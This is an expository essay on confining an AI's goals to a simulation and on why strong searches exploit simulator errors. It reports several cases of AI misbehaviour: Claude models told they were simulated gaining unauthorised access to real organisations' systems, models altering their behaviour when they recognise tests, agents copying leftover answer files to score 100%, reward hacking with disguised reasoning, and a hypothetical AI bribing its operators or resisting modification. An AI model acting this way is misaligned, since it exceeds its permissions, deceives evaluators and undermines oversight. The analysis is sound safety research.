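The variable u is the AI's score on the task, between 0 and 1, and (u|H1) means that this score counts only if H1 is true. If H2 is true, the AI receives 2 instead, regardless of how well it did on the task. T is the time step at which the AI presses the button, and r is a number slightly below 1, so rᵀ gets smaller the longer the AI waits.

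If the AI is sure of H1, it works on the task until further improvement is no longer worth the delay, and then presses the button. If it is sure of H2, it already has the highest possible payoff and can only lose by waiting, so it presses the button immediately. A program that runs correctly has no random bit flips, so from the outside H2 means that something in the real world is interfering. If the AI found that it had abilities the simulation's rules couldn't explain, it would also count them as evidence for H2.

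How suspicious the AI must be before it stops early depends on r. Let p be the probability that the AI assigns to H2, and suppose it has achieved nothing so far but could finish the task perfectly in k more steps. Pressing the button now is worth 2p. Finishing first is worth rᵏ(1 + p), because the AI then gets 1 if H1 is true and 2 if H2 is true. So it stops early only if p is greater than rᵏ/(2 − rᵏ). With 100 steps left and r = 0.999, the AI keeps working unless it is more than about 83% sure that something is interfering.

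Lowering r to 0.99 reduces that threshold to 22%, but it also makes the AI impatient. Even if it suspected nothing, it would rather stop with a half-successful treatment worth 0.5 than spend another 100 steps on a perfect one, whose value the delay would reduce to 0.37. Armstrong acknowledged that the formula might involve unfortunate trade-offs and could probably be improved. The threshold matters only when the evidence is ambiguous, because H1 rules out flipped bits, and a single unmistakable one would make the AI certain of H2.

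Armstrong had previously hoped for an AI that could know about outside influence and discount it. He planned to ask it for the best action that a particular machine, A, could compute, and to tell it that it was machine A. The AI could then infer that machine A could work out anything the AI worked out. That inference would fail if the AI changed, so the AI would have a reason not to modify itself. It would have the same reason to stop anyone else from modifying it, which is a preference about the real world. Armstrong thought it might devote an isolated part of itself to manipulating that world, and he abandoned the idea. In the 2016 version, the AI has no need to resist interference because it does best by shutting down.

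### Hibbard's argument and the bribe

Hibbard reaches a similar conclusion about the AI in his decision support system, whose goal also concerns only the simulated world. He warns against imagining the AI as a prisoner. A person confined to a simulation would want to get out because human motives concern the real world. The AI may know that its world is a copy of ours, but this gives it no more reason to escape into our world than people have to escape into the simulation. It also has no reason to behave well just to get released.

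The one exception is the bribe that Hibbard guards against, in which the AI would offer to work for the people running the simulation if they altered it in the AI's favour. In that case, the real world is useful to the AI as a means to its goal.

Mennen's AI would not make this offer, because its goal concerns only what follows from the simulation's original rules, and a run altered by the operators would no longer follow from them. Hibbard's AI cares about the run itself, including any changes people make to it. The two could behave identically for years, until Hibbard's AI saw a way to get the operators to intervene.

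Hibbard's precaution of not looking at a run until it ends suits Armstrong's procedure, which already goes one run at a time. But it works only if the AI doesn't care about later runs, because otherwise the AI could use the record of one run to make people an offer about the next. The precaution also rules out pausing the simulation to do a real experiment, as one of Armstrong's commenters suggested, since people would then be reading and responding while the AI could still benefit.

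Giving the AI a goal that concerns only the simulation does not change the motives of the people running the simulation. Hibbard points out that, even if the AI offers them nothing, they will realise it could serve their private purposes if they let it act in the real world. He wants developers to make awareness of this temptation a prominent part of their working culture and to publish their test results.

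### AI systems that already know about the real world

All these arguments depend on people being able to decide what an AI's goal refers to. They can do this for a planning program, but not in the same way for today's most capable AI systems. Developers train those on enormous amounts of text about the real world, adjust their behaviour with further training and then give them tasks in ordinary language. These systems have no written utility function that someone could restrict to a simulated room.

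Some proposals, such as *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, would instead keep the AI from knowing that it is in a simulated world. In a debate about such worlds, a defender argued that an AI could hardly persuade people to give it internet access if it had no concept of a laboratory or an internet. The critic expected developers to train their AIs on huge collections of modern text anyway, and so far developers have done so.

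AI systems with that training can often tell when people are testing them. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites the evaluator METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. The page also argues that a sufficiently capable AI would recognise the real world because it is detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. This counts against trying to control an AI by making it doubt that the real world is real. It counts less against Armstrong's proposal, which depends on what the AI wants and could still work if the AI knew the truth.

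In practice, developers have mostly just told AI systems that they are in a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents where this went wrong. In a set of security tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In July Anthropic had written that Claude appeared to believe these systems were part of the simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Claude had been reckless in pursuing its task.

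Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. When separate copies of it looked at individual pieces of evidence from the incident, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly made that judgement about only around 1%. In later experiments, stronger evidence that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not significantly change its actions, though it mostly stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered that company.

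These incidents don't refute Armstrong or Hibbard, because none of the AI systems had a goal that concerned only a simulation. They had a task they could pursue equally well in the real world, and they had been misinformed about where they were. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task or of attempts to evade oversight. But the incidents are good evidence that telling a capable AI it is in a simulation is a poor substitute for giving it a goal confined to one. Armstrong's 2016 AI would have had the opposite incentive, because evidence of the outside world makes it more inclined to stop. Developers could try to train a similar tendency into current systems by rewarding them for stopping and reporting when their surroundings don't match the description they were given.

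Testing whether such training had worked would be difficult. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer systems, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the result is weak evidence of what they would do in a real environment.

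Anyone using a current AI this way should also cut the simulation off from every network. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Another option is to have the AI write a narrower search program that scores designs only within the simulation. That program would have the kind of goal Armstrong wants, though people would still have to check its code for anything the AI had added for its own reasons.

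### The costs of a more realistic simulation

Even an AI with exactly the right goal can produce something dangerous, because that goal gives it no reason either to harm people in the real world or to avoid harming them. The more closely the simulation matches reality, the more likely a harmful solution is to work in the real world. A spell that poisons a village in a fantasy world does nothing in ours, but a virus designed to cure simulated influenza might infect real people if the simulated biology is accurate. Armstrong warns that some results could be dangerous even to observe.

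The danger depends on which parts of the world people copy into the simulation. Accurate chemistry brings the risk of real poisons, but it doesn't help an AI learn to deceive people the way accurate human minds do. If an AI finds words that get a simulated patient to accept a treatment, the same words may work on the researcher who reads the transcript, even if the AI was only trying to persuade the patient.

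Armstrong would rather leave human-like minds out of the simulation, but the sealed room needs a patient, so he suggests making the simulated human obedient and dumb. The AI then doesn't have to manipulate the patient, and can't use the patient for complicated work such as building another general intelligence inside the room. In case it builds one anyway, he would have people ask the AI whether the room has contained such an intelligence, and change the room until the answer is no. He prefers asking to forbidding because any definition of general intelligence will have gaps, and an AI has a motive to exploit them if it must satisfy a prohibition, but not if it only has to answer a question. Asking again requires an AI that doesn't care about later runs, because otherwise it might lie to avoid the changes.

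The patient might also suffer. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong replied that deliberate torture was very unlikely but a painful death was possible. He added that he knew people who might be willing to go through it if it cured cancer worldwide. The commenter answered that the patient could face long periods of intense pain unless someone explicitly told the AI to use anaesthetic before cutting.

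Rerunning the experiment, one of the proposal's main attractions, makes this worse, because a thousand month-long runs would add up to 83 years of advanced cancer. If the patient is conscious, restoring a saved copy after each death doesn't undo the pain that came before it. A volunteer could agree to this before being copied, but the copy might change its mind. Making the copy obedient, as Armstrong suggests for safety, would take away its ability to refuse.

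The simplest way to avoid the problem is to leave out the parts of the brain that could support consciousness, as in another commenter's proposal to simulate a brain-dead patient. For a liver tumour, this might have little effect on how well the simulation shows whether the drug kills the cancer. But it could no longer show whether the treatment causes unbearable nausea or confusion, so researchers would have to find that out from real patients.

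## Why a strong search finds the simulation's errors

An AI whose goal concerns only the simulation will use any of the simulation's rules that help, including the wrong ones. It doesn't need bad intentions or any idea of which rules are wrong. If the simulated liver breaks down a poison faster than a real liver does, treatments containing the poison will score too well, and a search through enough treatments will find them. If the simulation instead makes a good drug look toxic, the search discards it, and nobody learns that it would have worked.

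How much an error matters depends on how often the chosen solution runs into it, and on how many other solutions the search tried.

### How far a simulated score can be from the real one

The *simulation lemma* is a theorem about the performance gap, the difference between how well one solution does in the simulation and in reality. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the original to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove a version for a solution that gets a single score at the end:

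|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R × (E[ε₁] + E[ε₂] + … + E[ε_H])

J_real and J_sim are the solution's expected scores in reality and in the simulation, R is the maximum score and H is the number of steps. The error ε at a step is the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulation and its probability in reality. If a patient has a 30% chance of a fever tomorrow in the simulation and a 40% chance in reality, the error is at least 0.1. E is the average over the situations that this solution reaches. The performance gap is at most the maximum score times the sum of these average errors over all the steps.

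In the proof, reality and the simulation run side by side from the same starting point. As long as their histories match, the solution receives the same input in both and takes the same action. We then pair up the random events in the two worlds (a "coupling") so that they agree as often as possible, which leaves them disagreeing with probability exactly ε. The scores can differ only if the histories have split at some step, and then by at most R. The probability that they ever split is at most the sum of the probabilities of a split at each step.

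Ahmed and Khalil's statement averages over the situations that the solution reaches in reality, which people can't observe before the first real trial. The proof also works with the two worlds swapped, so people can average over the situations in the simulated run instead. They still need to know how wrong the simulation is in those situations.

Suppose a treatment is scored between 0 and 1, and the simulation has an error of 0.001 at every step. Over 100 steps the bound is 0.1, so a treatment that scores 0.9 in the simulation will score at least 0.8 in reality. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which is the largest possible difference between two scores, so the lemma no longer limits what the treatment could score in reality.

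Tasks that earn points at every step are worse, because an early error can spoil all the points that follow. For these tasks, the bound in the original lemma grows with the square of the number of steps that count. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces it with a tight bound. Even so, in the 1,000-step treatment, the chance that the two histories have split by the end can still be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

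These figures assume that the simulation is equally wrong everywhere. More realistically, it is accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong in a few strange ones. Suppose the error is 0.5 in a situation that ordinary plans meet once in 10,000 steps. Over 100 steps this adds 100 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.005 to the bound, and people who compare the simulation with reality on ordinary plans will probably never notice it. But if a search finds a plan that stays in that situation, the error adds 0.5 at every step, and the bound is useless after two steps. Ahmed and Khalil conclude that a simulation has to be accurate in the situations a given solution reaches, which they call coverage.

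People usually want to know which solution is best, as well as how good it is. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) includes a guarantee about the choice of solution. If no solution's simulated score is off by more than G, the solution with the highest simulated score is at most 2G worse than the one that is really best. In the worst case, the best solution's score is G too low and the chosen solution's score is G too high. The guarantee requires the limit G to hold for every solution the search could return, including the plan that stays in the strange situation.

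*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule out mistakes in the ranking. It calls a simulation exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the simulation but lower in reality. When a search can adjust a policy's action probabilities continuously, every simulation is exploitable unless its ranking of all the policies matches the real one exactly or, trivially, every policy scores the same. This holds even if the search considers only policies close to the best.

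The theorem doesn't give the size of the reversal, and a tiny one would do no harm, so the paper also gives a limit on how far ahead a policy can safely plan. Suppose a policy can earn up to 1 point per step, and the simulation's error is never above 0.001. If about 33 steps count towards the total, one policy can't score more than a point higher than another in the simulation and more than a point lower in reality. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.00001, extends this limit only about tenfold, to about 317 steps.

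### The best of many candidates

Suppose an AI tries N treatments that are all equally good, and the simulation's score for each is wrong by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. The scores are right on average, but people take the treatment with the highest score. Since the treatments are equally good, that is the one with the most favorable error. The chance that all N errors are below x is Φ(x/s)ᴺ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives an average largest error of about 1.5s for 10 treatments, 3.2s for 1,000 and 4.9s for a million.

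*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where managers choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. The disappointment shrinks as the projects' true values spread further apart, because luck is less likely to change which project ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this decrease because the simulation that produced them had an error.

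Auctions have the same problem, since the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar of coins worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

Usually some treatments are better than others. If their true values vary with standard deviation σ, on average a fraction σ²/(σ² + s²) of the winner's lead over the average treatment is real. When σ equals s, half the lead is real on average. The following figures are in units of s.

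| Treatments tried | Overestimate if all are equally good | Winner's lead if σ = s | Real part of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

With errors of this kind, a harder search is still worthwhile. The top-scoring treatment out of a million is better in reality than the top-scoring treatment out of a thousand, even though its score is less accurate. An error that all the treatments share doesn't affect the choice either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

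*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect on AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and a program scored them on a small set of test questions. In the simplest version of the procedure, the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. The researchers also scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions that weren't used to choose them. When the small set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on the 600. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

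After the first round, most of the rewrites made the instructions worse. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the best rewrite's apparent lead over the others was real, depending on the system and the task. For changes accepted in the first round, the average overestimate was 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 predicted by a formula that assumes normally distributed errors. The formula's predictions were much less close for individual tasks.

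Hu and Tang could reduce the error by adding questions, because a larger set resembles the whole population of questions more closely. More runs of a simulation reduce only the error that comes from chance within the runs, because any wrong rule is repeated in every run.

### Overestimating the winner and missing the best

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) give precise names to two kinds of damage. Like Peng and colleagues, they used domain randomisation, which means training robots under many different values of friction and other properties. A policy with adjustable settings θ has a true score J(θ), which is its average over all possible versions of the simulation. The search measures only Ĵₙ(θ), the policy's average over n sampled versions.

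The *simulation optimisation bias* compares the best score the search can see with the best score that is really available:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

It is never negative, because in any sample the winner scores at least as well as the truly best policy, whose sample score equals its true score on average. The *optimality gap* is how much worse the chosen policy really is than the best one, max J(θ) − J(θ_chosen).

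For example, suppose a robot will walk on ice or carpet, with equal probability. One gait scores 1 on ice and 0 on carpet, a second does the opposite, and a cautious third gait scores 0.8 on both. The cautious gait is best, with a true score of 0.8. If the search samples only one floor, it picks the gait that scores 1 there, which has a true score of 0.5. The simulation optimisation bias is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the optimality gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The robot's owners expected a score of 1, so their average shortfall is the sum of the two, 0.5.

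If the search samples two floors, they will differ half the time, and it will then choose the cautious gait. This halves both the bias and the gap. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias can't grow, on average, as the number of sampled versions increases. They use an estimate of the gap to decide when a robot has trained on enough versions. But their bias measures only the effect of having too few samples. If the real floor is wet grass, even a perfect score on ice and carpet doesn't show that the gait will work there.

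### When a few errors are enormous

The calculation for the best of many candidates assumed normal errors, which are almost never more than a few times their usual size. Suppose instead that one treatment in t² has an error of t or more, so that one in 100 is wrong by at least 10 and one in 10,000 by at least 100. The largest error among a million treatments will then be around 1,000. If the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best of the million is only about 5 better than average, which is far too little to offset an error of 1,000. The search therefore picks the treatment with the largest error, and its true value is about average.

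Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They write a candidate's score as its true value V plus an error X, and consider only candidates whose score is above a threshold t. As t rises, the average true value of these candidates approaches that of an unselected candidate if four conditions hold:

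- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a strong form of having a heavy tail. When two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- Very large true values are much rarer than very large errors. In symbols, tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p greater than 1.

They also prove a reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows, as it does for normal errors, and V is independent of X with a finite average and no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. Whether to search harder can therefore depend on the rarest errors, which people know least about.

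Kwa and colleagues examined two neural networks that score the answers of language models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They take this as an encouraging sign about the errors, but not as proof. A physics simulation could easily have worse errors. If some motion creates a little energy from nothing, a machine can repeat it thousands of times, and nothing limits how well the machine will seem to perform.

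The paper also suggests that the independence condition fails in practice. For a simulated treatment, this could make the result worse than the theorem implies. A random molecule usually has little effect on a patient, but one that the search chose because the simulated liver clears poison too quickly is probably poisonous.

Capping the score prevents enormous errors. If a treatment is scored only on whether the patient survives, it can't get more than a pass. But a search can still fill the list of passes with mistakes, especially when real successes are rare. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reports a comparison of thirteen AI judges that looked at images of robots and decided whether they had completed a task. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Suppose it is right 77% of the time on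 each, and one attempt in a hundred is a success. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will pass about 8 of the 10 successes and 228 of the 990 failures, so only about 3% of the passes are real.

### Searches that exploited their simulators

Programs were exploiting errors in simulated physics well before today's powerful AI. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam, and some learned to twitch small parts of their bodies so fast that numerical errors built up and pushed them through the water. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a later experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls. The researchers hoped for strategies that a person might try, but after they fixed one bug, the agents found others. The seekers eventually learned to get past the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes, which the physics engine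 should not have allowed.

Learned simulators have the same weakness. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent they had trained entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. The player had to dodge monsters' fireballs, and the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting. The researchers reduced the problem by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes the network's predictions more random. A trick that depends on the monsters responding in one exact way stops working when their responses vary, so the agent has to learn to dodge, though too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn.

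A Google project is closer to what Armstrong and Mennen had in mind, because people wanted a design they could build. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used an AI to design solar panels that stand up from a roof and catch more light in the morning and evening. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the panels' shape, and a simulator of sunlight and shadow calculated how much energy it would collect in a day.

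The first search found designs about four times as efficient as flat panels, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The researchers added a check that every panel connects to the ground through other panels. The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator checked for obstacles only at intervals, so light passed through solid panels and the stacks collected it several times. The researchers fixed that error too. After that, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than an existing human design with the same panel area.

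The real improvement was thus much smaller than the imaginary one and appeared later. This is to be expected when a good solution has to obey all the rules and a bad one only has to break one in a way that raises its score. The second exploit, light passing through a stack of panels, was also harder to spot than the first, a floating panel. Each time people repair the simulation, they remove the exploits they understand, and the search moves on to any that are left.

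A real trial can help correct the simulator's errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy found an error in the learned simulator, which made a box teleport into the robot's grasp when its hand moved into a lifting pose. The researchers ran that policy on the real robot, where the box presumably didn't move, and used the recordings to correct the simulator. This is an example of Mennen's second loop in which a failed trial harms nobody.

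Learned simulators can still be useful despite these failures. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a real robot had to lift a bottle, and its initial policy completed 10% of the stages of the task. Further training in two learned simulators produced policies that completed 25% and 30%. Training in imperfect simulators improved the policies, but nobody should have expected them to perform the same in reality as in the simulators.

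Some searches exploit the scoring rather than the simulated physics. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes learned simulators that produce videos of robots at work and are trained to score highly with an automated judge. Some videos get high scores even though the robot fails at its task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that in 2025 METR found OpenAI's o3 exploiting the scoring of its tests.

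In early tests without proper isolation, the agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) could read files left over from previous runs. They listed the folder, opened the old results and copied the expected answer to the current question word for word. On a set of 47 questions about contracts they scored 100%, but only 68.1% after the researchers removed the files and the agents' tools. Across all six sets of tests, the agents always scored 100% when they could copy the answers, and between 35.3% and 88.9% when they couldn't. The perfect scores therefore didn't show that some sets were much harder for the agents than others.

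### Whether a more capable AI would report the errors

A more capable AI than the programs that made these mistakes would probably recognise a floating solar panel as absurd. In the solar project, Google's coding agent Antigravity identified the floating panels and proposed the check that excluded them. But Antigravity's task was to find violations, under a human expert's direction, while the AI that designed the panels had the task of raising the score.

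Knowing about an exploit doesn't stop an AI from using it. In the tests with the leftover files, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found the correct answer and added, "We will output this exact string." It understood where the answer came from and had no reason to tell anyone.

The goal that Armstrong and Mennen recommend doesn't give the AI a reason to report the error either. The panels float under the simulation's rules, and an AI that cares only about the simulation doesn't care whether they would float on a real roof. An AI that wanted to cure real patients would have good reason to report the error, but it would also have the kind of real-world goal that the proposal is meant to avoid.

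People could make reporting the simulation's errors part of the task, since Armstrong already asks his AI to report its results. This again requires an AI that doesn't care about later runs, because people will repair the simulation after an honest report, and the next score will be lower. Punishing discovered exploits creates a similar problem within a single run, since a hidden exploit then scores better than a visible one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes disguised reasoning and multi-step deception among the behaviours of agents that exploit their evaluators.

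A better arrangement is to have a second AI look for errors in the simulation and reward it only for those that real-world measurements confirm. If people reward any report that sounds right, the AI will produce convincing reports that may be wrong, and the search for errors will have the same weakness as the search for treatments.

The second AI also has to know enough about reality to recognize where the simulation differs from it. An AI that has learned only from the simulation can't tell that the simulated liver is unusual, while one trained on the medical literature may notice immediately. But some proposals for confining AI, such as davidad's rule, would withhold that knowledge. People could give it to the AI that looks for errors and keep it from the one that searches for treatments, but they would still be exposed to an AI that knows about the real world, although one with a narrower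 job.

Ahmed and Khalil's project shows how far such checking can go. They hired two workers in Cairo to build desk lamps under an AI manager's instructions, then simulated the job, with a language model playing the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. In an early version, the manager reached its target of five lamps by taping strips of lights inside cardboard tubes. It had never tested this design, but the simulated lamps worked every time. The researchers made the simulation harder and had a separate AI check every run against a file of facts about the city.

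The audits missed an error in the file itself. In reality, technicians had finished their wiring late in 3 out of 5 cases. In the final version of the simulation, the wiring technicians kept all 20 of their promises, because nothing in the file specified that they should be late. They behaved as specified, so the auditor had nothing to object to. A comparison of how often things went wrong in the simulation and in the real project revealed the error. The most successful plans, which produced 9.2 lamps on average, would lose an estimated 1.2 to 2.3 lamps if the technicians were about two hours late on the day the workers collected the parts.

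If a cancer depends on an undiscovered mechanism, there may be no real record to compare the simulation with, and no AI can report that the mechanism is missing if nothing it knows suggests so. The AI could still list the simulated rules that its treatment depends on most, such as how quickly the liver clears the drug, and people could measure those in reality before giving the drug to anyone.

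## Examining the solution before using it

A simulated run leaves a complete record, including every action the AI took, every value that changed and the moment the patient recovered. But if the AI gave the patient forty drugs and adjusted the doses every hour, much of that record has nothing to do with the cure. Before using the cure, people need to know which actions mattered, how they worked and which of the simulation's rules they relied on.

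### Removing one thing at a time

The simplest test is to run the simulation again with one action left out. People can restart it from the same state with the same random numbers, so any difference in the result comes from the missing action. For example, if the patient still recovers without drug 17, the drug wasn't necessary for the cure.

Two drugs may do the same job, though, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both kills the patient. Testing every combination of forty drugs would take about a trillion runs. Testing the drugs one at a time, and leaving out each unnecessary one before testing the next, takes only forty. This usually ends with a short list from which no other drug can be removed, though a shorter list might exist.

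People can then keep the treatment fixed and change the simulation's rules one at a time. Suppose the cure fails when the simulated liver clears the drug at half the speed. Its success depends on that speed, so people should measure it in real livers. If the cure works at any plausible speed, the simulation's figure doesn't have to be accurate. People can also usefully change things that have no counterpart in reality, such as the length of a time step. A solution that works with only one step length relies on an error in the calculation. The stacked solar panels that collected the same light several times would have failed this kind of test, because the error came from how often the simulator checked for obstacles.

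In all these tests, people should rerun the same solution rather than let the AI search again. A new search in the altered simulation may well find a different solution, which would show that the problem can still be solved but not whether the first solution still works.

Once people have a theory of how the treatment works, they can test it by blocking the proposed mechanism. If the drug is supposed to kill the tumour by cutting off its blood supply, they can restore the supply while leaving the drug in place. If the tumour still dies, the theory is wrong or incomplete.

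Experiments like these reveal more than the record does. Li and colleagues describe a system for flying robots in which an AI could write small diagnostic programs, for example to move the camera or to test a suspected cause of failure. It completed 75% of its simulated tasks, compared with 48.3% when it had only the record of each run. They also give a reason to be wary of a diagnosis that seems to work. In a study of 252 failed robot programs, an AI recovered 85.3% within five tries when it received advice matched to the failure, and 86.1% when the advice was meant for a different failure.

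### One answer, a shortlist or a class of strategies

A single best answer takes the least work to examine, but it is also the most likely to owe its score to an error, since the search chose it for that score. It may also work only on the cases used to score it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried 67 mathematical problems on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best. One problem was to cover most of a square grid with as few tiles as possible. They asked for a method that works for every grid size but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for every perfect square, sometimes without identifying the principle behind it, but its results on other sizes were uneven.

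People can use a shortlist to see what the good solutions have in common. If the top thousand all use the same trick, either that trick is central to solving the problem or the simulation has one large error, and people know what to test next. A varied shortlist is also more likely to include a solution that works, which is partly why Armstrong suggested looking at an AI's top 1,000 candidate drugs. If each of 1,000 solutions has an independent 1% chance of working in reality, at least one almost certainly will, but if they all rely on one mechanism that has a 1% chance of being real, the chance that any of them works is still 1%. This is a reason to choose the shortlist for its variety of mechanisms as well as for its scores.

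In one broad class of strategies, people take only the idea from the AI's solution and work out the details themselves. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a problem about finding small sets of points with a certain geometric property. AlphaEvolve's construction used surfaces so complicated that a second AI had difficulty analysing it. The mathematicians used simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability and got a better result than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known. This needed experts who understood the problem well. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise relies on mathematicians to design the scoring, interpret what AlphaEvolve finds and supply the general proof.

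### Interest rates of −1%

Armstrong imagines an AI that is given a simulated economy and proposes to "set interest rates to −1%". At that rate, a saver with $1,000 in the bank would have $990 a year later. The proposal might be a brilliant insight or the result of a flaw in the simulation.

Suppose the record shows that unemployment fell because firms borrowed more and hired people. People would next check whether anything in a real economy would prevent this. Banknotes keep their face value, so a real saver who is losing 1% a year can withdraw the money and put it in a safe. If the simulation has no cash, nobody in it can do that. People can add cash, with a realistic cost for storing and insuring it, and run the same policy again. If storage costs 0.2% a year, savers will empty their accounts and the policy may fail, but if it costs 2%, most will leave their money in the bank. The result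 then depends on the storage cost, which people can measure. Switzerland's central bank kept its rate at −0.75% for more than seven years without mass withdrawals of cash, which is encouraging, although Swiss banks charged few ordinary savers.

People can also simulate rates of −5% and −20%. If unemployment keeps falling in proportion, the simulation lacks whatever limit exists in reality. A rate of −1% might still be within that limit, but the simulation can't show whether it is.

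A third test is to look for another way to get the same effect. Firms deciding whether to borrow consider the interest rate after inflation. A rate of −1% with 2% inflation and a rate of 1% with 4% inflation both come to about −3% after inflation. If the second combination reduces unemployment just as much in the simulation, the AI has found that very cheap borrowing reduces unemployment, and the stated rate doesn't have to be negative. Armstrong similarly notes that people may be able to achieve negative rates "in effect" by some other means.

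Builders could instead rule out negative rates from the start. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an AI central bank that Hinterlang and Taenzer trained in a simulation of the American economy, using data from 1987 to 2007. They set a floor of zero for interest rates. The AI's rule did over 35% better than common rules and the actual policy of the period, as measured by how far the simulated bank missed its goals. The floor was sensible, because the American rate never fell below about 1% in those years, so the data couldn't show what happens at −1%. But a floor rules out negative rates even when they are a real insight rather than the result of a flaw in the simulation.

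### The flu cure that kills people years later

In Armstrong's other example, people give an AI detailed simulations of biology and epidemics and ask it to cure the flu. It designs a virus that rewrites people's DNA to make them almost immune. The researchers understand how this works, test it and release the virus. A few years later the virus kills everyone, which eliminates the flu completely. Armstrong concludes that people have to establish that the mechanism they have found is the only one.

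A longer run would help, but only if people compare the result with their explanation. Suppose flu cases fall by 70% for three years and by 100% from the fourth. Partial immunity explains the first figure but not the second, and anyone who looks for the reason will find that no people are left in the simulation.

Blocking the known mechanism is a more systematic test. People leave the virus in the simulation but cancel the immunity, so that everyone catches flu as easily as before. If immunity were the whole explanation, flu would return to its usual level and stay there. But flu still disappears in the fourth year, so something else must be causing the decline.

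This would miss a harmful effect that has no influence on flu. If the virus also made people blind, the blindness would barely change the number of flu cases. To catch that, people have to simulate two populations from the same starting point, one with the virus and one without, and compare everything the simulation records, including deaths from all causes. Armstrong suggests defining death within the simulation and checking whether the AI's solution involves it.

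These checks all fail if the run ends before the deaths begin. Extending the run to a whole human lifetime solves that problem but gives errors more time to grow, so seeing no harm in year sixty is weak evidence of safety. The checks also fail if the simulation has no rule connecting the change in DNA to the fatal disease, because the simulated people will stay healthy however long the run lasts and however often it is repeated. Only research on real cells, animals and people can reveal a missing rule.

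### Correcting the simulation and running it again

Georgiev and colleagues had to correct and rerun an experiment based on a guessing game. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model, which had been given the function and told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found ways of asking that made the language model mention the function, and its best programs just got better at this. The researchers then allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers, which stopped the leak, but the language model often answered wrongly, and the resulting program was less reliable than they had hoped.

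The leak was easy to see in the replies, but later flaws may be harder to spot, as with the solar panels. In a robot experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI judge missed a larger share of one kind of failure as the robot improved. The robot sometimes left an object hovering over a tray instead of putting it down. Adjusting the robot's program raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Before the adjustment, the judge wrongly passed 31.1% of the hovering objects. Afterwards, it passed 50.0% of the remaining ones, because more of them were below the tray's rim, where it rarely noticed the gap.

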